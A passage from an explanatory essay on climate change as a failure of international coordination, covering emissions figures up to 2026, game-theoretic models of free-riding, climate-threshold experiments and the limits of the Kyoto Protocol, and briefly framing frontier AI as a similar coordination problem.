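# Climate change as a failure of international coordination, and what it implies for frontier AI

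## Climate change as a coordination problem and the record since 1992

Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet and the resulting changes in weather, seas and ice. People cause it mainly by burning coal, oil and gas and by clearing forests. Governments agreed in 1992 to keep it from becoming dangerous, and their delegates have met almost every year since to work out how. Yearly emissions of greenhouse gases, which trap heat near the Earth's surface, grew by about half over roughly the same period.

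Social scientists usually describe climate change as a coordination problem. Almost every country would be better off if all of them cut emissions, but no country can bring that about alone, and each has some reason to wait for the others. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, now raises a similar question about whether rival states can hold back together when each might gain by going ahead.

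### Why this harm is hard to coordinate on

Carbon dioxide (CO2) causes most of the warming. It mixes through the atmosphere within about a year of being emitted, so a tonne emitted in Texas warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne emitted in Bangladesh. A country that burns coal therefore gets all of the electricity but only a small part of the harm from that warming.

CO2 also accumulates in the atmosphere. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026), part of a yearly accounting of where CO2 comes from and where it ends up, estimates that people released 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2025, or 42.8 billion tonnes of CO2. The oceans took up 3.2 billion tonnes of that carbon, the land took up 3.6 billion, and about 4.4 billion stayed in the air. The remaining half a billion is unaccounted for and reported as an error term. This yearly buildup has raised the concentration of CO2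 from around 278 parts per million in 1750 to 427.7 in 2026, an increase of 54%.

Much of the carbon dioxide that stays in the air will keep warming the planet for centuries. People born in 2150 will live with the effects of emissions from power stations in 2026, but nobody represents them in climate negotiations.

Economists call a stable climate a public good because everyone benefits from it, whether or not they contributed to it. This allows free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit of others' efforts without doing a proportionate share, as when one owner in a block of flats lets the neighbours pay for a new roof. The neighbours can take that owner to court, but no court can force countries to contribute. No country can stabilise the climate alone, either. China, the largest emitter, produces 32% of the world's fossil CO2, according to *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, a summary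 from the Global Carbon Project, the research network that compiles the yearly emissions accounts.

Because the harm depends on the total CO2 that has built up, scientists can calculate a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. In 2026, the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures was about 150 billion tonnes. Emissions at that year's rate of 43.3 billion tonnes would use it up in about three and a half years.

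A looser limit allows some more time, but not much. In HeadTopics' *Globale CO₂-Emissionen sinken um 0,4 Prozent auf 38,2 Gigatonnen* (2026), Julia Pongratz, one of the scientists behind the accounts, put the budget for 1.7°C at about 510 billion tonnes, or twelve years of emissions at the current rate. In the same article, the climate economist Christoph Minx said the budget for 1.5°C was already used up.

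Once the 1.5°C budget is used up, the world faces overshoot, meaning the amount and time by which warming exceeds 1.5°C before it comes back down. If warming passed 1.5°C in 2030, peaked at 1.8°C in 2050 and fell back to 1.5°C in 2100, the overshoot would peak at 0.3°C and last seventy years. Bringing warming back down requires removing CO2 from the air, since ending emissions only stops more from accumulating.

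### From the 1992 convention to Antalya

In 1992 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. The convention's members have held a conference of the parties, or COP, nearly every year since 1995. In 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for industrialised countries. The Copenhagen summit of 2009 ended in a short political accord. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries agreed to hold warming well below 2°C, to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and to write their own climate plans, here called national pledges. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. COP31 met in Antalya, Türkiye, from 9 to 20 November 2026 and closed without adopting its main political text.

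### Emissions and temperatures in 2026

The broadest measure of emissions counts all greenhouse gases, converting each into the quantity of CO2 that would cause the same warming (its CO2-equivalent). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific assessment body, estimates the 1990 total at about 38 billion tonnes. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates the 2025 total at 58.4 billion tonnes in *The Point of Return*, the 2026 edition of its yearly Emissions Gap Report, which compares what countries promise with what their goals require.

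The 2025 total was about 0.1 billion tonnes lower than in 2024, well within the margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes either way. Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) also explains the dip. Emissions from fossil fuels rose, but emissions from land use fell by about half a billion tonnes, partly because 2024 had been an exceptionally bad year for wildfires and 2025 was more ordinary.

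The Global Carbon Project counts only CO2, but its figures run a year further. It projects that fossil emissions (coal, oil, gas and cement) will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. It also projects 5.1 billion tonnes from land use, mostly deforestation and burning peat, which would bring the total to a record 43.3 billion. The rise comes entirely from land use. If land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have fallen to around 42.6 billion (Carbon Brief, *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026*, 2026).

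The headline "record" and "decline" are both best estimates, and each holds only by a thin margin. The projected change in fossil emissions ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Land-use emissions are even harder to estimate, and the uncertainty for 2025 is more than half the size of the estimate.

Fossil emissions dipped partly because the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which raised oil prices and led people to burn less oil. In We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026), Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the accounts, attributed about half of the fall to the war and the wider crisis in the Middle East, and didn't rule out a rebound in 2027. His colleague Corinne Le Quéré called a rebound likely once the oil tensions end, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Emissions rebounded after both the financial crisis and Covid.

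Emissions growth has slowed over the past decade, which is a better guide than a single year. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over 2016–25, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. Fossil emissions still grew by about 0.9% a year, but the total grew more slowly because land-use emissions averaged 21% less than in the previous decade.

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C so far. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue, and 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their national pledges and then keep up similar efforts. The projection falls to about 2.1°C if they also meet all their net-zero targets, including those for the middle of the century. A net-zero target is a promise to cut emissions to a level that removals can balance. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports all three projections.

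UNEP's last three editions, the earlier two of them summarised in the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, show how little these numbers have moved lately:

| UNEP edition | Warming by 2100, current policies | Warming by 2100, pledges carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The outlook under countries' pledges improved in 2025, but most of that improvement was then lost. In Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 edition, attributed the reversal to the American withdrawal from Paris and upward revisions to past emissions. Because of the withdrawal, UNEP replaced the American pledge with current American policies in its calculations. This made the gap between what countries promise and what they are doing appear to shrink, although hardly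 any government had done more.

A difference of a tenth of a degree shouldn't carry much weight here. Seven weeks before the October report, UNEP published *Limiting Overshoot*, which put warming under current policies at roughly 2.6°C rather than 2.8°C, according to Carrier Management (2026).

UNEP also estimated the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C it still considers possible. Warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. The national pledges, carried out in full, would cut them by 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035. The 2035 pledges therefore cover between a quarter and a third of the cut needed by then. Every five years of emissions at the present rate add about 0.1°C to the peak.

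Getting back down looks harder still, because it requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air over the century and storing it permanently. Planting forests already removes a substantial amount, but deforestation releases more. All the newer methods together, such as machines that filter CO2 out of the air, remove about two million tonnes a year, which the Global Carbon Project equates to less than thirty minutes of fossil emissions.

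### What "failed" means

Governments have failed on their own goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The world hasn't crossed that line yet, because the goal refers to an average over decades rather than a single year such as 2024, which was above 1.5°C. But UNEP now calls the crossing "imminent and unavoidable" and blames decades of insufficient emissions cuts.

The other half of the Paris goal, "well below 2°C", is still physically possible, but nothing governments have promised would meet it, even in the 2.1°C scenario.

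The case for partial success starts from the warming projected before the Paris Agreement. Projections have since fallen, and according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), UNEP holds that the agreement played a key role in lowering them and in spurring renewable energy.

Even so, the improvement is modest. UNEP's 2015 report, which already counted countries' pledges for the Paris summit, projected roughly 3 to 3.5°C of warming. The equivalent projection today is 2.6°C. On that comparison, a decade of diplomacy, policy and technology has lowered projected warming by roughly 0.4 to 0.9°C. That reduction is worthwhile, but it leaves projected warming well above both Paris limits.

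The energy system offers better evidence of partial success. *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) cites UNEP's findings that, since the Paris Agreement, renewable energy has boomed, coal and oil supply has grown more slowly than forecasters expected, and climate policies have cut emissions in many places. Global Carbon Project researchers estimate that the growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles avoided about 500 million tonnes of CO2 in 2026, offsetting two-thirds of the extra emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise have caused. China accounts for half of the emissions that clean technologies avoid.

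None of this shows how much the agreements themselves achieved. A change in UNEP's method produced about a third of the drop in its projections between the 2024 and 2025 editions, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The pledges that countries submitted under the Paris Agreement for 2025 "barely moved the needle", according to the University of Oxford's summary. Solar panels might also have become cheap and plentiful under a different agreement, or without one. A fair test of coordination would compare today's world with one in which governments had never negotiated, which nobody can observe.

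Minx counts it as a success that emissions have roughly held level, but he adds that they have to stop, because the concentration in the air keeps rising for as long as they continue. In 2026, with emissions close to flat, the concentration rose by another 2.2 parts per million.

"Failed" is a fair word if it means that governments missed the limit they had agreed to pursue and, thirty-four years after the convention, have not brought global emissions into a lasting decline. It would be wrong to claim that nothing changed, or that the world would be no hotter without the effort.

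Some countries have also shown that cuts can be affordable. Between 2016 and 2025, 40 countries significantly reduced their fossil emissions while their economies grew, up from 22 in the decade before, according to We Demain. HeadTopics counts 59 since 2019, including the United States, Australia and the whole European Union. UNEP's tally, which covers all greenhouse gases and doesn't take growth into account, shows that 63 countries lowered their emissions over the past decade and 124 raised them. India's fossil emissions are still rising, by a projected 4.4% in 2026, as it builds infrastructure and buys air conditioners with an energy supply that still depends largely on coal.

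## Why each country gains by leaving the cuts to others

An emissions cut can be affordable and still be a poor deal for the country that makes it, because that country pays the whole cost while most of the benefit goes abroad. Economists measure the benefit with the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm caused by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A government that looks after only its own people counts only their share of that harm.

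### What a country does when it acts alone

Nordhaus (2015) calculated in *Climate Clubs* how far this leaves the world from the best outcome. In his model, each government chooses its climate policy once to maximize its own country's economic welfare, and nobody rewards or punishes it for the choice. The model leaves out trade and assumes that countries differ only in size, so each emits the same amount per dollar of output and loses the same share of its output to a given amount of warming.

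A country's welfare W is then its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus the climate damage it suffers:

Wᵢ = Qᵢ − αμᵢ²Qᵢ − γθᵢE

Q is output, and μ is the fraction of its emissions that the country cuts. The constant α sets how expensive cuts are, and because μ is squared, each further cut costs more than the one before. In the last term, E is world emissions, γ is the global social cost of carbon, and θ is the country's share of world output, which is assumed to equal its share of the damage.

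If the country cuts one more tonne, the damage it suffers falls by θᵢγ. The cut costs it 2αμᵢ/σ, where σ is the tonnes it would emit per dollar of output if it made no cuts. The country keeps cutting until the cost of the next tonne reaches θᵢγ. A government can get the same result by charging emitters θᵢγ per tonne, since firms will then make every cut that costs less than the charge. A country acting alone therefore sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the global social cost of carbon. If it counted the harm to everyone, it would set the price at γ.

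To get the world average, multiply each country's price by its share of world output and add up the results:

average price = γ × (θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃² + …)

The sum of squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl index, is about 12% for national economies. The average carbon price is therefore about 12% of the efficient one in the non-cooperative outcome, where each country does only what serves its own interest given what the others do. Under Nordhaus's cost formula, the cuts themselves are also about 12% of the efficient level. In his more detailed RICE-2010 model, which covers twelve regions over many periods, the price is 11% of the efficient one.

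Because the shares are squared, most of that 12% comes from a few large economies. A country with a quarter of world output adds 6.25 percentage points to the index, while a country with 1% adds 0.01. A small country acting alone has almost no reason to cut its emissions.

The price formula holds for other cost curves, but the 12% figure for the cuts depends on the curve Nordhaus chose. His assumption that damage is the same share of output in every country is shakier. He made it mainly for simplicity, since evidence on national damages is sparse outside rich countries. A hot, poor country may lose much more per dollar of output than a cool, rich one, which would give it a stronger reason to act than its size suggests. Nordhaus still thought the non-cooperative outcome roughly described climate policy in 2015.

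### Ten countries and a $50 cut

Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries and the global social cost of carbon is $200 a tonne. Each country has a tenth of world output, so it bears $20 of the harm from any tonne and sets its carbon price at $20. If one country could cut a tonne for $50, the world would avoid $200 of harm, four times the cost. But that country would spend $50 to save itself $20, so it would not make the cut.

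All ten face the same choice. If every country makes a $50 cut, emissions fall by ten tonnes, and each country avoids $200 of harm and comes out $150 ahead. But each would do better still if the other nine cut and it didn't. One country's net gain looks like this:

| | None of the others cut | All nine others cut |
|---|---|---|
| The country makes its cut | −$30 | +$150 |
| The country refuses | $0 | +$180 |

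Refusing leaves the country $30 better off in either column. If all ten refuse for this reason, each gets nothing instead of the $150 it could have had.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, defines it by three features, all of which the example has. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Each player gains when others cooperate. Everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates than if everyone does.

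The Ink's *The case for climate unilateralism* gives similar figures for the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 American law that subsidised clean energy. It puts the cost at roughly $80 per tonne of emissions avoided. Avoiding a tonne would save the world $200, but only about $40 of that would go to Americans. Congress passed the law anyway, so governments don't always do what the model predicts.

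Whether a country gains by leaving the cuts to others depends on how large the damage is, and one recent estimate is large enough to change the conclusion for the biggest economies. Conventional estimates are based on how economies respond to changes in local temperature, while *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay for Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) uses changes in global temperature. It estimates that one tonne of emissions causes $226 of harm to the United States alone and $216 to the European Union alone. At those values, each could eliminate over 80% of its emissions, about ten times the cut that conventional estimates would justify, and still benefit overall even if nobody else did anything.

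Countries would still have an incentive to free-ride. In Nordhaus's figures the United States bears about 16% of the world's damage, so damage of $226 a ton at home would imply roughly $1,400 worldwide, and an American government counting only its own damage would stop well short of the efficient price. That wouldn't matter much, because most American cuts cost less than $226. But a country with 1% of the damage would stop at about $14, and its dilemma would be as real as before. If Bilal and Känzig are right, free-riding can't explain why the two big Western economies have been turning down cuts that would pay for themselves.

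### Why repetition helps less than it seems

Governments set climate policy repeatedly, which ought to help them cooperate, because a country that free-rides this year may find that others cut their emissions less next year. Game theorists have proved, in results known as folk theorems, that if countries care enough about the future, any number of them can sustain full cooperation by threatening to retaliate.

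The simplest such threat is a strategy called Grim. Every country cuts until one fails to, and after that none ever cuts again. In the example, a country that skips one year gains $30 and then loses $150 in every later year, so it would be foolish to skip. But if a country does skip, the other nine must each give up $150 a year forever to carry out their threat. All ten would be better off if they forgave the lapse and started again, and Barrett points out that nothing stops diplomats from meeting to renegotiate. A country that expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear the threat.

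A milder threat has the same weakness. Under a strategy called Getting-Even, the other nine countries stop cutting for one year while the offender makes its cut, and then everyone resumes. The original offence cost each of the nine $20. Punishing it costs each of them $130, because they get $20 from the offender's cut instead of the $150 they would get if everyone cut, so they would rather leave the offence unpunished.

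With only three countries, the threat would work. Suppose each cut still costs $50 and brings every country $20. Full cooperation is then worth $10 a year to each country, but the two punishers each get $20 if they don't cut while the offender does, so punishing pays better than forgiving. With four countries, full cooperation is worth $30 to each, and forgiving pays better. In a case like this one, Barrett's rule is that the threat works only if the number of countries is no more than the cost of a cut plus its benefit to one country, divided by that benefit. Here that is 70 divided by 20, or 3.5. Nordhaus describes the same difficulty in large groups, where "the punishments punish the punishers".

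In Barrett's model, countries can only cut or not cut, so they cannot impose partial penalties. Other theorists are more hopeful. In *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011) propose strategies meant to withstand both free-riding and renegotiation. *Cooperation on Climate-Change Mitigation* (2016) uses simulations to explore a treaty that achieves efficient climate policy without an outside enforcer. The treaty must be subgame perfect, meaning that no single country gains by departing from the plan, even after another country has broken it. The Grim strategy is also subgame perfect, and it fails only when countries can agree together to forgive.

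Repetition makes cooperation possible in theory, but the threats that sustain it are hard to believe in a world of nearly 200 countries, partly because countries in these models can punish defectors only by emitting more. Irwin concluded in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a 2008 World Bank background paper, that cooperation does better when cooperators can punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation. Nordhaus's proposed tariff on countries that stay out of the agreement would punish them in this way.

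### Games about a shared danger

In the models described so far, each tonne of emissions does the same harm. But the climate may contain thresholds, such as a level of warming beyond which a large ice sheet collapses. Fear of crossing one could in principle give countries a selfish reason to cooperate, and researchers have tested this in games played for money.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, it paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept the money they had left. If the fund fell short, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. Only about half of the groups reached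 the target even at a 90% risk, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reran that version. At the lower risks, most groups failed.

The failures at lower risk are weaker evidence of free-riding than they seem. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a study of how AI models play the same game, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) proved that players who care only about their average winnings have reason to reach the target only if the risk is at least 50%. A player who contributes an equal share of the target pays €20 and keeps €20. At a 10% risk, a player who contributes nothing keeps €36 on average, so groups that gave up on the target were making a sensible gamble. At a 50% risk, the two options are worth the same.

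The 90% version is the real test because a player who gambles in it keeps only €4 on average. If the other five pay their shares, the sixth does best to pay too. If the others pay nothing, the sixth can't reach €120 alone and might as well keep the money. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident that the others will. Half of the groups still failed, although players in this version could not announce their plans beforehand.

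Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players announce plans and varied what they knew about the danger. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and started with exactly enough money to buy them all. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05, which represented the ordinary benefit of slowing climate change. The danger was that every member would lose €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Each student also received €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could end up owing money.

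Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions. In the first, the students knew both the loss and the threshold. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel settled the unknown values at the end.

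| What the students didn't know | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Average pledged per group | Average bought per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 147 chips | 151 chips |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 chips | 156 chips |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 158 chips | 77 chips |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 chips | 80 chips |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did no harm, but all twenty groups that didn't know the threshold for triggering it suffered the loss. Students in these groups pledged slightly more than the others but then bought about half as many chips. Only four of the groups bought enough to have any chance of escaping the loss, at best a 20% chance, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. Only two of the fully informed groups failed, each because a single student bought far fewer chips than promised.

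### Why an uncertain threshold brings free-riding back

When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have bought 15 chips each, the tenth student decides the outcome. Free-riding doesn't pay, because the student would save the €6 that 15 chips cost but lose €15 in the catastrophe that followed.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. A chip costs €1, and its buyer gets back 20 cents, made up of 15 cents from the lower risk (1% of €15) and the usual 5 cents. The group as a whole gains €2. The buyer pays the whole cost and gets a tenth of the benefit, as each of the ten countries did with the $50 cut, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

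The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate before cooperation fails. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, one chip lowers the risk by ten points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer, which is more than it costs. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, a chip is worth only 80 cents, which is less than it costs. Buying stops being worthwhile when the range is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that cooperation broke down where the theory predicted. With the range of 145 to 155, four groups in ten bought enough to be safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With the range of 140 to 160, every group failed.

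Real thresholds are much less certain than that. One widely discussed estimate, cited by Barrett and Dannenberg, puts the danger point for the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The 2026 level of 427.7 is already inside that range. The 1.5°C and 2°C limits don't remove the uncertainty, because governments chose them and no known threshold lies at either one. Nobody can convert chips into parts per million, but this range doesn't seem narrow.

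The effect of uncertainty looks weaker in a newer experiment. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, again used groups of six playing ten rounds, with 240 participants at the University of Western Australia. Each participant had $40, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of what its members had left. Players made proposals and pledges before the first round and again before the sixth. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, while groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance.

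But the second kind of group contributed $101 on average, only 15% less than the first kind. A group of purely self-interested players would have contributed about $11. With so wide a range, the best joint plan was to contribute about $107, so these groups came close to it. Their poor odds came mostly from the range itself. Contributions fell over the rounds, as they would if people gradually lost faith in one another, but they did not collapse as they had in Magdeburg.

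Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 made no clear difference. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, contributions rose and the chance of escape went up to 61%, though with ten groups per version this could be luck. The average group in that version would have been completely safe if each player had contributed about $2 more, but only two of the ten groups contributed enough to be completely safe.

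### What students can and cannot show about states

Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to the versions at random and changed one feature at a time, so the uncertain threshold itself must have caused the collapse. They never mentioned climate change, which rules out the students' opinions about it as an explanation. Researchers can't isolate a cause this way in real negotiations, because nobody can rerun them with a better-known threshold.

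The experiments are a much weaker guide to how much any government will cut. The players were anonymous students who had equal means and stood to lose the same amount. They risked a few euros or dollars of their own and found out the result before they went home. A government spends its citizens' money and answers to people who disagree about how to spend it, and many of those who will benefit aren't born yet. It also has tools that the students lacked, such as trade penalties or help for poorer partners. Some of these differences make cooperation harder and others make it easier, so the experiments don't show whether states would do better or worse than students.

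A few studies have made the games more realistic. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) let players tell one another how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go. Communicating this helped even in culturally mixed groups, mainly because cooperative players became less likely to give up when the fund fell behind. Committed free-riders did not change their behaviour. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues had players elect representatives to decide for them, whom they could later vote out. The voters favoured representatives who used extortion, which in game theory means getting others to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the gains for one's own side.

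## Why binding treaties stay small or weak: the Kyoto Protocol

Governments can negotiate a treaty in which they choose their emissions cuts together and legally commit to making them. Countries that join are bound by international law to keep that commitment, but joining is voluntary.

### How many countries join

Barrett modelled that choice in three steps. First, every country decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to cut emissions, choosing whichever option gives them the most in total. Finally, each outsider decides individually whether to cut its own. Barrett assumes that members always do what they agreed, an assumption that favours the treaty.

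Each country's emissions cut is worth b to every country that doesn't cut and d to every country that does, and in the simplest case b and d are equal. Cutting costs a country c. If z countries cut, each of them gets dz − c and each of the others gets bz. Outsiders never cut, because cutting costs a country more than it gains from its own cut (c is larger than d).

If a treaty has k members, each gets dk − c when they all cut and nothing when they all give up, so as a group they cut only if k is larger than c/d. Once the treaty has just enough members to meet this condition, no member wants to leave, because the rest would then stop cutting. No other country wants to join, because the members will cut anyway. Membership therefore settles at the smallest whole number above c/d.

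In one of Barrett's examples there are five countries, b and d are both 3, and c is 4. Since 4 divided by 3 is 1.33, two countries join. The payoffs for every possible size of treaty show why it can't grow:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 |

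If all five countries have joined, one that leaves raises its payoff from 11 to 12, because the other four still do better by cutting emissions than by giving up. The next to leave goes from 8 to 9, and the one after that from 5 to 6. Countries stop leaving when two members remain. If one of those two left, the other would lose by cutting alone and would stop, so the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0.

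The two members get 2 each and the three free-riders get 6 each, for a total of 22 out of a possible 55. Every country would rather be a free-rider, so if they choose in turn, the first three stay out and leave the last two to sign.

The same rule applies to the ten countries that could each make a cut that costs $50 and is worth $20 to every country. Since 50 divided by 20 is 2.5, three would sign. Each would gain $10, while the seven outsiders would gain $60 each.

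Barrett's model allows large treaties only when they achieve little. If b and d are both 1 and c is 149, 150 countries can all cooperate, and each gets 150 − 149, or 1. They all stay because if one left, the other 149 would gain nothing by continuing to cooperate.

Suppose the cost then falls from 149 to 10. Full cooperation would now be worth 140 to each country instead of 1, yet only 11 countries would sign, because cutting is worthwhile for 11 countries even if the rest do nothing. The total gain would be 1,540 out of a possible 21,000. Cheaper cuts make the treaty more valuable, but they also reduce the number of members it needs, and a country has no reason to join if the others will cut without it.

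These treaties are self-enforcing agreements, which hold without an outside authority because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994) had already concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. Both results rest on the simplifying assumptions that countries are identical and, as in the repeated games, can punish one another only by cutting emissions less. Barrett notes that trade sanctions could support more cooperation.

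### Joining is harder to secure than compliance

When Barrett wrote, scholars were arguing about whether treaties need penalties. Abram and Antonia Chayes held that states mostly keep their promises because of international norms, and that treaties rarely use sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance is high only because governments avoid promising anything difficult.

Barrett granted the Chayeses their point by assuming perfect compliance, and still found that only two of the five potential members would join the treaty. He concluded that cooperation is limited mainly by the difficulty of deterring countries from staying out, and that enforcing compliance is secondary. A member that cheats can do the others no more harm than it would by leaving, so a threat strong enough to stop countries from leaving will also stop them from cheating.

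A treaty can also attract more members by requiring less of each, as Harstad (2024) shows in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the theory. Negotiators who can't penalise countries that stay out therefore tend to have to choose between a demanding treaty with few members and a weak one with many.

### How an incomplete treaty could hold more countries

Harstad's survey also covers the standard model, in which countries choose how much to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. No treaty in this model has more than three members, whatever the climate damage or the cost of cuts. Doubling the damage doesn't enlarge the treaty, because members respond with deeper cuts, which raise the benefit of membership and the saving from leaving by the same factor. In a treaty of four, a member's payoff is 4.5 units if it stays and 6 if it leaves. In a treaty of three, the two payoffs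 are equal, so no member gains by leaving.

Real treaties are larger than the model predicts. The average environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Part of the gap may come from the model's assumption that when one country leaves, the others stay. If members expect one departure to lead to more, larger treaties can survive. For example, a treaty of four would lose a member and settle at three. Each country in a treaty of five therefore knows that its own exit would shrink the group to three, so all five stay. By the same reasoning, treaties of 8, 13 and 20 can hold together.

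Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found another way a treaty could attract many members. In their model, countries both emit and invest in clean energy. If the treaty sets both emissions and investment, at most three countries join. If it sets only emissions and leaves investment to each government, many more may join.

The reason is that countries expect to negotiate new cuts when a treaty expires. A country that has built a lot of wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it for a bigger cut next time. Governments anticipate this and invest less before each new round of talks. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A long treaty postpones the problem, which returns each time a short treaty is about to expire.

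If one expected member stays out, the others think it will join next time, so they sign a short treaty instead of locking in the smaller group. Until the next talks, they invest no more in clean energy than they would without a treaty. The absent country suffers from the extra emissions along with everyone else, which makes staying out less attractive. When all the expected members join, they sign a long treaty and avoid this underinvestment.

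The possible size of such a treaty depends heavily on costs. Suppose governments value the next period at 90% of the present one. Harstad's formulas then allow up to 21 countries if the cost of clean energy rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy, but only four if it rises twice as steeply.

Eichner and Kollenbach, in a reply with the same main title, added to the model a second kind of clean technology, which countries can build quickly. Governments have no reason to hold back on investing in it before new talks, because it is ready in time to help with the current treaty. If it is cheap enough, countries rely on it, the hold-up problem stops mattering, and the treaty shrinks back to two or three countries. Cheap solar power therefore weakens this reason to join a treaty, even though it is good for the climate. Eichner and Kollenbach note that solar and onshore wind farms take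 less than two years to build, while offshore wind farms take four to thirteen and their power costs more than solar.

Harstad therefore suggests that leaving clean investment out of the Kyoto Protocol was not necessarily a design flaw. That may be right in general, but the mechanism could hardly have worked for Kyoto, because it requires members to choose the treaty's length after they see who has joined, as Harstad recommends in his notes. Kyoto's negotiators fixed a five-year period in 1997, before any country had ratified, so the remaining members could not respond by withholding a long treaty when the United States stayed out.

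### Who took on Kyoto's targets, and who refused

The protocol set emission limits for 38 developed and formerly communist countries, according to *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). On average, the limits for 2008–2012 were 5% below 1990 emissions. Each country received allowances equal to its limit and could trade them with the others. It could also buy credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries, which had no limits.

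The US Senate had objected to that division before the negotiators reached Kyoto. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, a non-binding measure with 65 sponsors, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997). The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, and any new American limits unless developing countries accepted limits of their own in the same period (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*). The Senate called the exemption for developing countries "environmentally flawed".

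The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed it because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President*, 2001). The 80% figure is plausible as a share of the world's population, but the countries with limits produced far more than a fifth of its emissions. Two weeks later Bush announced that the United States would not implement the protocol, as Coon (2001) recounts in *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

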